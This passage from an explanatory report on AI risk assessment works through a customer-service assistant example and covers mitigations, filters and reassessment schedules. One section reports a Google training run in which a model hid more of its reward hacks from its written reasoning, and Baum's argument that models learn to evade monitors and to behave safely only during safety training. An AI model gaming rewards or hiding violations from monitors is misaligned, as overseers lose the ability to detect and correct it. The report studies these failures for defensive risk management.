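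The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each necessary stage, because an attack fails if any of them fails. The researchers put the chance of collecting the data at 90%, of controlling the malware remotely at 90%, and of encrypting the files at 80%. Those three stages alone reduce the chance of success to 65%. Most of the $0.8 million is the victim's recovery cost. Ransom adds only about $165,000 on average, since roughly 70% of victims do not pay.

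As a check, the researchers calculated that the criminals would earn about $210,000 each before costs, which they found plausible. Across all such criminals, that implied about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check cannot confirm each input, but it would have revealed a very large error in the total.

The effect of AI was much harder to estimate. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert considered 50 combinations of a number to estimate and a benchmark task, and for each combination gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then estimated again. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the figure for a world without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that baseline. Another gave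 the same answer for every task, regardless of its difficulty.

The process took so much time that the researchers used human experts only for this scenario. For the others they had a language model play five different security specialists. They also ran the simulated specialists on the ransomware scenario, to compare them with the humans. For probabilities, the simulated answers were within 6% of the human ones on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they were up to 70% lower. The simulated specialists produced these estimates of yearly damage:

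| AI that attackers can use | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available in October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks in the model | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

OpenAI's Astra, which met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability in 2026, is probably closer to the second row than the first. In both rows, the high estimate is at least roughly 100 times the low one. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

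With the AI of 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states. The simulated specialists thought that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. Some of the apparent fall came from this method, because the narrower ranges cut off the rare, very high values that pull up an average.

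Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which is sensible given ranges like these. The model is more useful for comparing scenarios and for finding the estimates that most affect the result. It assumes that attackers get full use of the AI despite any safeguards and that defenders do not improve, though effective safeguards or better defences could lower the damage. To estimate residual risk, a developer would have to account for the chance that an attacker gets past its safeguards.

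### A first estimate for the invented assistant

The developer of the invented assistant can use the same kind of chain and has the advantage of being able to observe most of the links. It makes its first estimate before adding any safeguards. Suppose trial logs show that the record search fetches another customer's data in 1 in 1,000 conversations. At 2 million conversations a month, the model could disclose that data in 2,000 of them.

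To find out how often it would, the team creates 300 different conversations of this kind with fake customer records and runs each one through the complete system. The assistant discloses the other customer's data in 3 of them, or 1%:

2,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 3/300 = 20 disclosures a month

Three disclosures is a small count, and another 300 tests might easily have produced one or six. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for this uncertainty, runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or from 4 to 58 disclosures a month. If the true rate were at the lower end, the team would have had only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more disclosures, and if it were at the upper end, a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer.

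The developer's limit is 2 disclosures a month. Even the low end of the interval is twice that, so the team can conclude without a more precise estimate that the assistant is not fit for release. The central estimate is 20 a month, twice the 10 that human staff would make on the same volume. If 1 disclosure in 200 leads to serious harm, as the developer's specialists estimated, the assistant would cause a serious case about every ten months at that rate.

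A result of no disclosures would have been harder to interpret. The limit of 2 disclosures in 2,000 exposed conversations is a rate of 0.1%. An assistant that leaked at 0.5%, five times the limit, would still produce no disclosures in 300 tests about 22% of the time.

The interval covers only chance variation in the 300 tests, not an error in the estimate for the other link. If the search fetches the wrong data in 1 conversation in 500, every figure doubles. The fake records may also be tidier than real ones, and the team may have written politer questions than an angry former husband would ask. Running 30 conversations ten times each would have been less work, but replies to the same conversation tend to be similar, so the interval would have been too narrow. Data from live use can correct some of these errors, but only after the assistant has started talking to real customers.

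### Risks too rare to count

The developer could count disclosures because they are fairly common and because leaking a fake record harms nobody. It can't count pandemics started with a model's help in the same way, because they would be rare and deadly. Critics of quantitative modelling object that the inputs for such events are guesses, and that multiplying them only makes them seem more credible. Errors do compound. If each estimate in a chain of five steps is three times too low, the result is 243 times too low.

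Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, and that extreme losses are difficult to estimate by intuition. Estimates for loss of control over an AI system have no relevant history to start from.

In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent attacks with biological weapons puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because twenty years without a given kind of catastrophe rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual probability above about 14%. Nearly all of those years also came before AI models could give attackers much help.

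Risk modellers reply that a developer will decide whether to release its model in any case, and that without numbers it will rely on a vaguer guess. Breaking the path to a catastrophe into steps at least shows which parts can be measured. An uplift study can show whether novices complete a laboratory step more often with a model's help, though no study can show how many of them would want to. The nuclear industry has long used expert judgement where it lacks accident data. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks and the yearly figures barely change, its builders know that something is wrong, whereas a prediction of "significant" damage would be consistent with almost any outcome.

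The critics are right that no single figure for a rare catastrophe deserves much trust. A wide range can still be enough to reject a system if even the low end exceeds the limit, as it did for the assistant. But a low estimate based mainly on opinion is a poor reason to release a model that might help to kill thousands of people. Before relying on the overall estimate, the developer should look for evidence on the step with the least support.

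Some risks will still lack a usable estimate. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* includes among its minimum steps tracking important risks even when nobody can yet measure them. The register entry for such a risk should describe the scenario in full, list the probability as "unknown" rather than make up a number, and note which study or test would narrow it down.

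## Choosing mitigations and testing whether they work

The hypothetical customer-service assistant would disclose another customer's data an estimated 20 times a month, and its developer has set a limit of 2. The developer could make the assistant fetch fewer records, retrain the model, filter the replies, or warn the businesses that use the assistant. Some of these measures depend on much more going right than others do, and product-safety standards rank those measures lower.

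### Design first, warnings last

ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets out three steps for reducing risk. A manufacturer first removes as much of the hazard as it can through design, then adds guards and other protective devices, and uses warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. On an office shredder, the first step is a feed slot too narrow for fingers, the second is a switch that stops the blades when someone opens the lid, and the third is a warning sticker. Ziosi and colleagues explain that a feature of the product itself will probably keep working, whereas even a good guard can fail and people may ignore a warning.

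CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18228 applies this hierarchy of risk control to AI. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, lists the stages as inherently safe design, protective measures, and user information and training. The wording may still change, since the German public enquiry on the draft ran until 11 November 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the AI Act text that requires providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. Protective measures are for "risks that cannot be eliminated". VDE's reading that Article 9 sets no such priority therefore seems too generous to providers, because one that started with a warning would have to explain why no better design was feasible.

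### Four places to intervene

Ziosi and colleagues apply the same idea to generative AI by dividing mitigations into four levels: data, model, system and wider ecosystem. They place the data level first because it comes closest to removing the hazard.

Before training a model, a developer can filter the data by using software to find and remove documents on, for example, making a virus more infectious. Ziosi and colleagues report emerging evidence that filtering can robustly prevent a model from learning about complex scientific and engineering subjects. It works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. It is also expensive and makes mistakes, particularly across the many languages of the internet. But removing knowledge after training seems to be less reliable. "Unlearning" algorithms train a finished model to lose a capability. They suppress it in most situations, but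 attackers can restore it with carefully designed prompts or further training.

Fine-tuning works at the model level: people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and further training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The invented developer could use it to train the model to ignore records that belong to someone else. Fine-tuning can shape everyday behaviour, but it does not stop determined attackers. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. We can't calculate a failure rate from that total without the number of attempts. Training on people's approval can also make a model flatter its users at the expense of the truth.

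An output filter is a system-level measure in which a separate program, often a smaller model, reads each reply and blocks harmful ones before the user sees them. The developer can improve the filter without retraining the main model, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that filters can become less accurate as models and users change, and miss harmful replies or block legitimate ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on the coverage of its misuse safeguards and on their robustness to attack. A developer needs to test both, because a filter that covers every topic on a list may still fail when someone rephrases the request.

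Ecosystem measures help other organisations protect themselves. One example is a model card, a document that describes a model's intended use, test results and known limits. It reduces risk only if someone reads it and acts on it. But according to Ziosi and colleagues, the sections on limitations and evaluation, which deployers need to decide what protection to add, are among those that developers fill in least often.

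These four levels do not correspond neatly to the three steps in Guide 51. Filtering the training data would not help the invented assistant, because the addresses it leaks come from live records. The best design measure for this assistant is a system-level one, lookup code that returns only the logged-in customer's records. A developer should therefore judge each measure by how it interrupts the particular chain of events that leads to harm.

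The hypothetical developer adds this restriction first. How well it works depends on whether each deployer has linked its files to the right customers. The developer has not measured that yet, so it keeps its estimate at 20 disclosures a month and adds an output filter.

### What counts as proof

CEN-CENELEC define verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that specified requirements have been fulfilled. The value of this depends on the requirement. If it says only that the assistant must have an output filter, a screenshot of the settings page is enough to verify it. A more useful requirement states the effect, such as the share of disclosures the filter has to stop. That share is a control indicator, and the developer can work out the target from its limit and its estimate:

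Required share stopped = 1 − 2 ÷ 20 = 90%

The same calculation gives a target of 96.6% for the upper estimate of 58 disclosures a month. If the filter stops 95% of disclosures in tests, it meets the target for the central estimate but not for the upper one.

The developer also needs to know how reliable the 95% figure is. If the filter was tested on 400 leaking replies and caught 380, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 97%. The figure also depends on how the replies were obtained. The assistant leaks in about 1% of conversations in which it has someone else's record, so collecting 400 natural leaks would take around 40,000 test conversations. Writing the replies by hand is quicker, but staff will tend to write addresses in a standard format that a filter easily recognises. They may not think of a reply that says the customer's former wife has moved to "the flat above the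 bakery".

Tests have to use the same configuration that customers will use, including the model version, instructions, tools and filter settings, because small differences can matter a great deal. For example, the filter might examine complete replies in the test, while the live application displays each reply word by word as the model writes it. The filter could then detect every leaked address, but only after the customer had read it.

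Test length also matters. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers evaluate many behavioural controls on short interactions, while some of the worst harms build up over time. They cite a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of separate chats with ChatGPT that included harmful advice. A test of single replies could miss such a pattern. Similarly, a caller could ask the assistant for a street in one message and a house number in the next, so some tests should run over several messages.

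A mitigation can also create new risks. At 2 million conversations a month, a filter that wrongly interrupts 0.1% of them would interrupt 2,000 conversations to stop about 19 disclosures. That may be acceptable if the affected customers can quickly reach a person, but not if they are left without an answer about a missing medicine. If the filter mistakes unfamiliar surnames for someone else's data, the interruptions will mostly affect certain groups. The log of blocked replies also creates a risk because it stores the details the filter is meant to protect. The developer should add these risks to its register and assess them like any others.

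### Fewer warning signs, more shortcuts

An indicator can improve while the problem gets worse. In October 2026, Google gave an example from training a model to solve tasks. Such models sometimes use shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, known as reward hacking. The shortcut may appear in the reasoning the model writes while working towards an answer, which developers can read for signs of trouble.

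Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, introduced Google's account of its safety work on the model. To estimate the effect of training a model on its written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. In that run, the training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's report:

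| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The second row suggests that the model was taking more shortcuts, and the third that it was hiding more of them. Someone who looked only at the first row would have concluded that it was taking fewer. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

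In a comparable run without this pressure, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the fall. But this comes from one small run and one comparison, so the percentages may not hold for other models.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of result. Suppose a model earns 10 points for finishing a task, can finish it only by breaking a safety rule, and loses 20 points if a monitor catches it. With a monitor that catches 40% of violations, breaking the rule earns 2 points on average:

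10 − 0.4 × 20 = 2

Obeying the rule earns no reward, so training favours breaking it. A monitor that catches 60% of violations makes the average reward for breaking the rule negative, but further training may then teach the model to avoid detection. If the detection rate falls back to 40%, the average becomes positive again. Baum concludes that better monitors help, but that developers must keep improving them as models learn to evade them, and that more training can make a system less safe. The analysis shows how the incentives can go wrong but does not measure how often they do.

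The hypothetical developer can avoid part of this problem by not using its output filter in training. If it fine-tuned the assistant to produce fewer blocked replies, the assistant might learn to leak less or to word addresses in ways the filter misses, and the number of blocked replies would fall in either case. To tell the two apart, the developer needs a second measure that isn't used in training, such as a check by people who know which fake record each test reply should contain.

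Baum also argues that a model able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to follow safety rules only during safety training. Tests that resemble real customer conversations are therefore more informative than questions about whether sharing addresses is wrong.

### One filter or two

With a filter that catches 95% of disclosures, the central estimate falls from 20 a month to 1, which is within the limit. The upper estimate falls from 58 to 2.9, which is not. A second filter looks like an easy solution, and if it catches 90% of disclosures independently of the first, only a tenth of the remaining ones get through:

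20 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.1 a month

Independence means that the second filter catches the leaks the first one missed at the same rate as any others. This is unlikely if both are language models trained on similar examples. Both will detect a street name followed by a number but may miss "the flat above the bakery". If the second filter catches only 30% of what the first one missed, 0.7 disclosures a month remain, seven times the figure given by simple multiplication. The upper estimate would be about 2.03, still just above the limit.

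The second filter could catch 90% of all disclosures but only 30% of those the first filter misses. To find out, the developer has to run it on those misses alone. The test with 400 leaking replies would provide only 20 misses, so the developer would need to collect more. A filter that works differently from the first is more likely to help. For example, it could compare every reply with the other customers' records that the search fetched, instead of judging from the wording whether an address looks private. Both filters would still stop working if they ran on the same server and it failed, or if the same faulty update switched them off.

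The developer decides against the second filter because it would interrupt more legitimate conversations and, on the pessimistic assumption, would prevent only 0.3 disclosures a month. The residual estimate with the first filter alone is 1 disclosure a month.

### Accepting the residual risk

Under ISO/IEC 42001, designated managers decide whether to accept the estimated residual risk. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's text of Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system overall.

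Judging the overall risk is harder. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with individual risks and often don't explain how to combine them. Some older industries let a large reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another. That makes sense when both are risks of the same injury, but it is hard to defend when one is a leaked address and the other is a wrongly refused refund. The hypothetical developer would do better to require each risk to meet its own limit, then check whether several of them affect the same people.

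Meeting the limit may not be enough either if the developer could reasonably reduce the risk further. If the lookup code is easy to restrict, the developer shouldn't skip that step just because the filter already brings the estimate below 2.

The draft European standard calls the records and other documents from this work the risk management file. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft also sets out methods for judging whether a set of measures can achieve an acceptable level of risk. Berkeley's *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* recommends recording the options a developer considered and the reasons for its choices, which makes it harder to forget later that a safer option was available.

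Some frontier developers go further and write a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues caution that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may give false confidence when the risks are hard to model. For the customer-service assistant, a short record would be enough:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Limit | 2 disclosures a month and 1 per million conversations |
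| Residual estimate | 1 a month, with a range of 0.2 to 2.9 |
| Mitigation counted | Output filter that caught 95% of disclosures in tests |
| Mitigation not counted | Restriction in the lookup code, whose effect is still unmeasured |
| Option rejected | Second filter, because it may miss the same leaks and would interrupt more conversations |
| Main doubts | Few leaks in the first test; fake records may be tidier than real ones |
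| Decision | Limited release, with conditions |
| Accepted by | Head of product, with the agreement of the director in charge of oversight |

The head of product owns the risk and could accept it alone if the estimated range were entirely below the limit. This range extends from below the limit to above it, so the decision depends on how much weight to give the upper end, and the head of product benefits from an early launch. The director should therefore have to agree as well, after reading a written opinion from the head of security.

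The developer should run more tests before any release. If another 3,000 exposed conversations produced 30 disclosures, the same 1% rate as before, the range after filtering would narrow to about 0.7 to 1.4 a month, all below the limit. The developer should also test the filter on more cases, because this range is calculated as if the 95% figure were exact.

A limited release can help show how often the search fetches the wrong record from a deployer's real files, which more tests with fake records cannot do. At 200,000 conversations a month, a tenth of the planned volume, the developer would expect about 200 wrong fetches a month if the lookup restriction had no effect. That is enough to notice if the true rate were twice as high. Even the upper estimate for disclosures at this volume is only about one every three and a half months.

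A smaller volume reduces the number of people at risk, but it does not make each conversation safer. The upper estimate is still 1.45 disclosures per million, above the limit of 1, so the director would be accepting a known chance of exceeding the limit. The record should include that acceptance and its expiry date, the maximum volume, the test results that would allow full release, and the person who can switch the assistant off. Without an expiry date, the limited release could continue indefinitely because nobody would have to review the decision.

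A developer should also decide whether to approve a system for internal use. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about how frontier developers approve systems for their own staff than about how they approve public releases, even though the most advanced systems often run inside the company first. At the invented developer, the same managers should decide whether to accept the risk before employees try the assistant on real customer records, because an employee may be a customer's violent former partner.

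## When to repeat the assessment

The hypothetical developer estimated 1 disclosure a month for one version of the customer-service assistant, handling 2 million conversations a month. A new model or customer can make that estimate wrong, so the developer has to decide in advance when to assess the risk again. It can set fixed dates and also name triggers, which are events or measurements that require it to reassess before the next date.

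### Why a developer needs both

Suppose the developer reassesses the system only in January and July. If it replaces the model in February, customers use an unassessed system for five months. If little has changed since January, the July assessment may repeat a lot of work without adding much new information.

A change that should trigger a new assessment can go unnoticed. Customers may gradually start asking the assistant about medicines, without any single day on which its use changed. Updates can also be too small to trigger an assessment individually. If each of five rewordings of the instructions raises the leak rate by 15%, the rate doubles, although no single change looked significant. Repeating the assessment on fixed dates as well ensures that someone checks the combined effect of such changes.

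| Trigger | What may have changed | What the invented developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Almost any behaviour, including some the supplier did not mean to change | Repeat all tests before switching |
| Further training | Habits from earlier training, such as ignoring other people's records | Repeat the leak tests |
| New tool or use | The harm the assistant can do | Write new scenarios, then test them |
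| Growth in users | The number of people at risk, and the mix of customers and records | Recalculate, and check whether new deployers' records resemble the tested ones |
| New attack | The share of attempts that the safeguards stop | Try the attack on the assistant |
| Better way of drawing out capabilities | Nothing in the system, but earlier tests may have missed something | Rerun old tests with the new method |
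| Incident, at the firm or at a similar one | Confidence in the assumptions behind the estimate | Find the assumption that failed and correct it |

Developers can easily overlook better ways of drawing out capabilities as a reason to repeat an assessment, because the model itself hasn't changed. In 2024, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. But once a better technique becomes common, attackers can use it too, and a score obtained without it is a weaker guide to what they could do.

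### What ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU Code require

ISO/IEC 42001 lets each firm choose its planned intervals and decide which changes are significant, so a firm that planned one assessment every three years and kept to its plan could satisfy an auditor on this point. The requirement is more useful if the firm sets specific rules. Software can detect "a 25% rise in monthly conversations", whereas a busy team that would prefer to carry on could dispute whether there has been "substantial growth".

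Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment before it places a model that poses systemic risk on the market. It also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points set out in its safety framework. It can automate these tests, and it may define the trigger points by time, computing power used in training, stage of development or who has access, among other things.

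The signatory also gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, serious incidents and advances in testing methods. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the reassessment before offering the changed version.

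A signatory also updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. Exceptions include models that have not changed and models that a more capable one will replace within a month. The signatory reviews the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt that the framework is adequate or that staff are following it.

This combination is sensible. Its weak point is "reasonable grounds", because the signatory usually sees the evidence first and has a commercial reason to find it unconvincing.

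### The companies' own schedules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It includes every public model, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend) than the models in earlier reports. These rules are from version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest version Anthropic listed in early December.

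Anthropic needs a separate analysis between reports when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public, or when an internal model is found to pose significantly greater risks of the kinds just mentioned. In the second case, it has 30 days to publish the analysis. About once a year, an outside reviewer also checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

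OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires assessment of new systems that advance the frontier, smaller updates that turn out unexpectedly capable, and changes in how OpenAI offers a model that make earlier reports inapplicable. It sets no regular interval for retesting. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models for every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that accounts for better algorithms, and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning. By September 2025, it had replaced these intervals with an assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and another when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

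Anthropic has also loosened its schedule. Its original policy called for tests every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's capabilities, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. A slightly late test is better than a punctual one if it finds more. But a longer interval is safe only if the triggers work, and these depend on the company's judgement because they use words such as "meaningful" and "significantly".

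California's frontier AI law requires all three companies to review their frameworks at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Outside review adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had access to extensive private data, which probably made the review much better. But readers learned of a possible warning sign sixteen weeks late, so it was less useful as a warning.

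### How quickly a test result expires

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

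A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in training) then completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer checkpoint also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. A developer that reassesses only when a model gets a new name would have missed this result.

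AISI spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy. As Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, the institute worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a planted weakness for models to find. This one had none, and it followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. AISI published the results on 1 December:

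| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders responded, and a set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) therefore warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. The results also do not show how the models would fare against an alert security team. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran without safeguards, so their absence cannot explain why the newer models did so much better.

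The jump from 0% to 100% success probably exaggerates how much the models improved. If an attack requires 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in about 82%. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a second testing organisation, Irregular, shows a smaller but still large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On tests with real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on "Easy" challenges and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge.

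For a safety assessment, though, the abrupt change matters most. A developer could have truthfully argued that GPT-5.6 Sol was unable to break into Zero Energy, but the same argument would have been false for its successor. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A risk model based on the assumption that attackers would only reuse known tools would need a new scenario as well as a new score.

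The range has also lost much of its value as a test. The success rate has already reached 100%, so a stronger model may finish faster or more cheaply but cannot raise it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Leaving a margin

If a developer tests a model just below a threshold in January, its next model may be over the threshold well before July. The result has to be low enough to leave room for progress until the next test. For an indicator that grows at a steady rate, the calculation is short:

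Margin = 2^(months until the next test ÷ months per doubling) = 2^(6 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

The four-month figure is based on the length of tasks that models can reliably complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*, Anthropic says this length now doubles about every four months, compared with seven months in a March 2025 measurement. Suppose a developer sets a threshold at tasks that take a person 40 hours and tests its models every six months. It should start preparing protections once a model can do tasks of about 14 hours. At the older pace, it could have waited until about 22 hours.

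Even 14 hours may be too late, because the developer also needs time to run the next test and add new protections. If these together take another three months, the margin has to cover nine months. It then rises to about 4.8, so the developer should act at about 8 hours.

The growth rate is uncertain too. Anthropic also says that Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, could do four-minute tasks and that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, could do 12-hour ones. That is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. At that pace, a six-month interval needs a fourfold margin. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, but the comparison shows how much a modest change in the assumed growth rate changes the margin.

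A developer can also work backwards from the threshold to set the date of the next test. A model that manages 20-hour tasks is one doubling below the 40-hour threshold, so if task length doubles every four months, the next test is due in less than four months, even if the regular schedule sets a later date. This seems better than a fixed interval for any indicator close to its limit.

The formula does not suit every indicator. A percentage score cannot keep doubling, and an all-or-nothing test such as Zero Energy may show no progress until a model passes. The trend also describes successive models, whereas a single released model improves more slowly, mainly through better tools and prompts. If every new model gets a full test before anyone uses it, the margin only has to cover that slower improvement.

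Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. In 2024, Anthropic reported that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it could not confidently predict one with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

Anthropic now considers expectations when judging whether it has met the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met that threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that the model itself probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible. Acting on a forecast gives a company more time to prepare, but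 it is harder for outsiders to check an expectation than to repeat a test.

### Before release and inside the company

A developer that assesses a model only before public release may assess it too late. By then, its staff may have been using the model for weeks to write code, run experiments and train the next model. A flaw in the model could then affect the company's other systems, including the tests meant to find such flaws.

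A preliminary result can itself trigger further assessment. When early tests of Astra could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, OpenAI expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls before release, without waiting for a final score.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's review before internal deployment. The company's policy is less strict about when the public must be informed. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model, starting when it determines that the model poses significantly greater risks rather than when staff first use it. A slow determination therefore also delays publication.

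In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further with a US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast AI may improve AI (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or deploying one internally (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

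At the same time, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights (the numbers that make up a model) from theft, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

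The company will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to improve future models. This gives evaluators a chance to find a problem before it carries over to a successor. Two weeks is enough for automated tests and some expert attacks, but short for a new user study or an outside review. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer. Even if Anthropic found on the day training ended that a model posed greater risks, it could start using the model for this research 16 days before it had to publish its analysis.

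Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying training. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's paragraph on the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have moved to later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal pause between models. Both points are fair. The delay would be more convincing if Anthropic had published its normal training schedule beforehand, or stated what the security and alignment work had to achieve before training could start.

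Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had already made a similar criticism of earlier slowdowns. In September, Fortune (2026) quoted him calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" in place of ad hoc decisions. A trigger written in advance is predictable, and an outsider with access to the results could verify that the company acted on it. To its credit, Anthropic delayed before any incident occurred, but the delay was still at the company's discretion.

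### What repeated assessment costs

Rerunning an existing test can be cheap. Twelve runs on Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost come to about $2,000 in model use. But building the range took five months of specialists' work, and AISI now needs a harder test. Continuous assessment is therefore most expensive when the old tests stop being informative and a developer most needs new ones.

Staffing is probably the tighter limit. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and more than 100 others are following, but a small firm cannot do that. If every minor change had to wait for a full assessment, the firm's engineers would start describing their changes as insignificant or delay security fixes to avoid the queue.

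A quick test for small changes and a full one for large changes is a reasonable compromise, as long as the developer knows what the quick test can miss. The hypothetical developer could run 300 conversations in which the record search has fetched someone else's data, and count how often the assistant discloses it before the filter acts. At the old rate of 1%, it expects 3 disclosures. Suppose that 8 or more oblige it to run the full test of 3,000 conversations:

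| True disclosure rate | Expected count in 300 conversations | Chance that the quick test leads to a full one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (unchanged) | 3 | About 1% |
| 2% (doubled) | 6 | About 25% |
| 5% (five times as high) | 15 | About 98% |

The quick test rarely raises a false alarm and would almost certainly detect a serious fault, but it would miss a doubling of the disclosure rate three times out of four. After such a doubling, the full test would be expected to produce 60 disclosures instead of 30, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The developer can therefore use the quick test whenever it rewords the instructions, and run the full test every three months and before any change of model.

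### The assistant takes on more work

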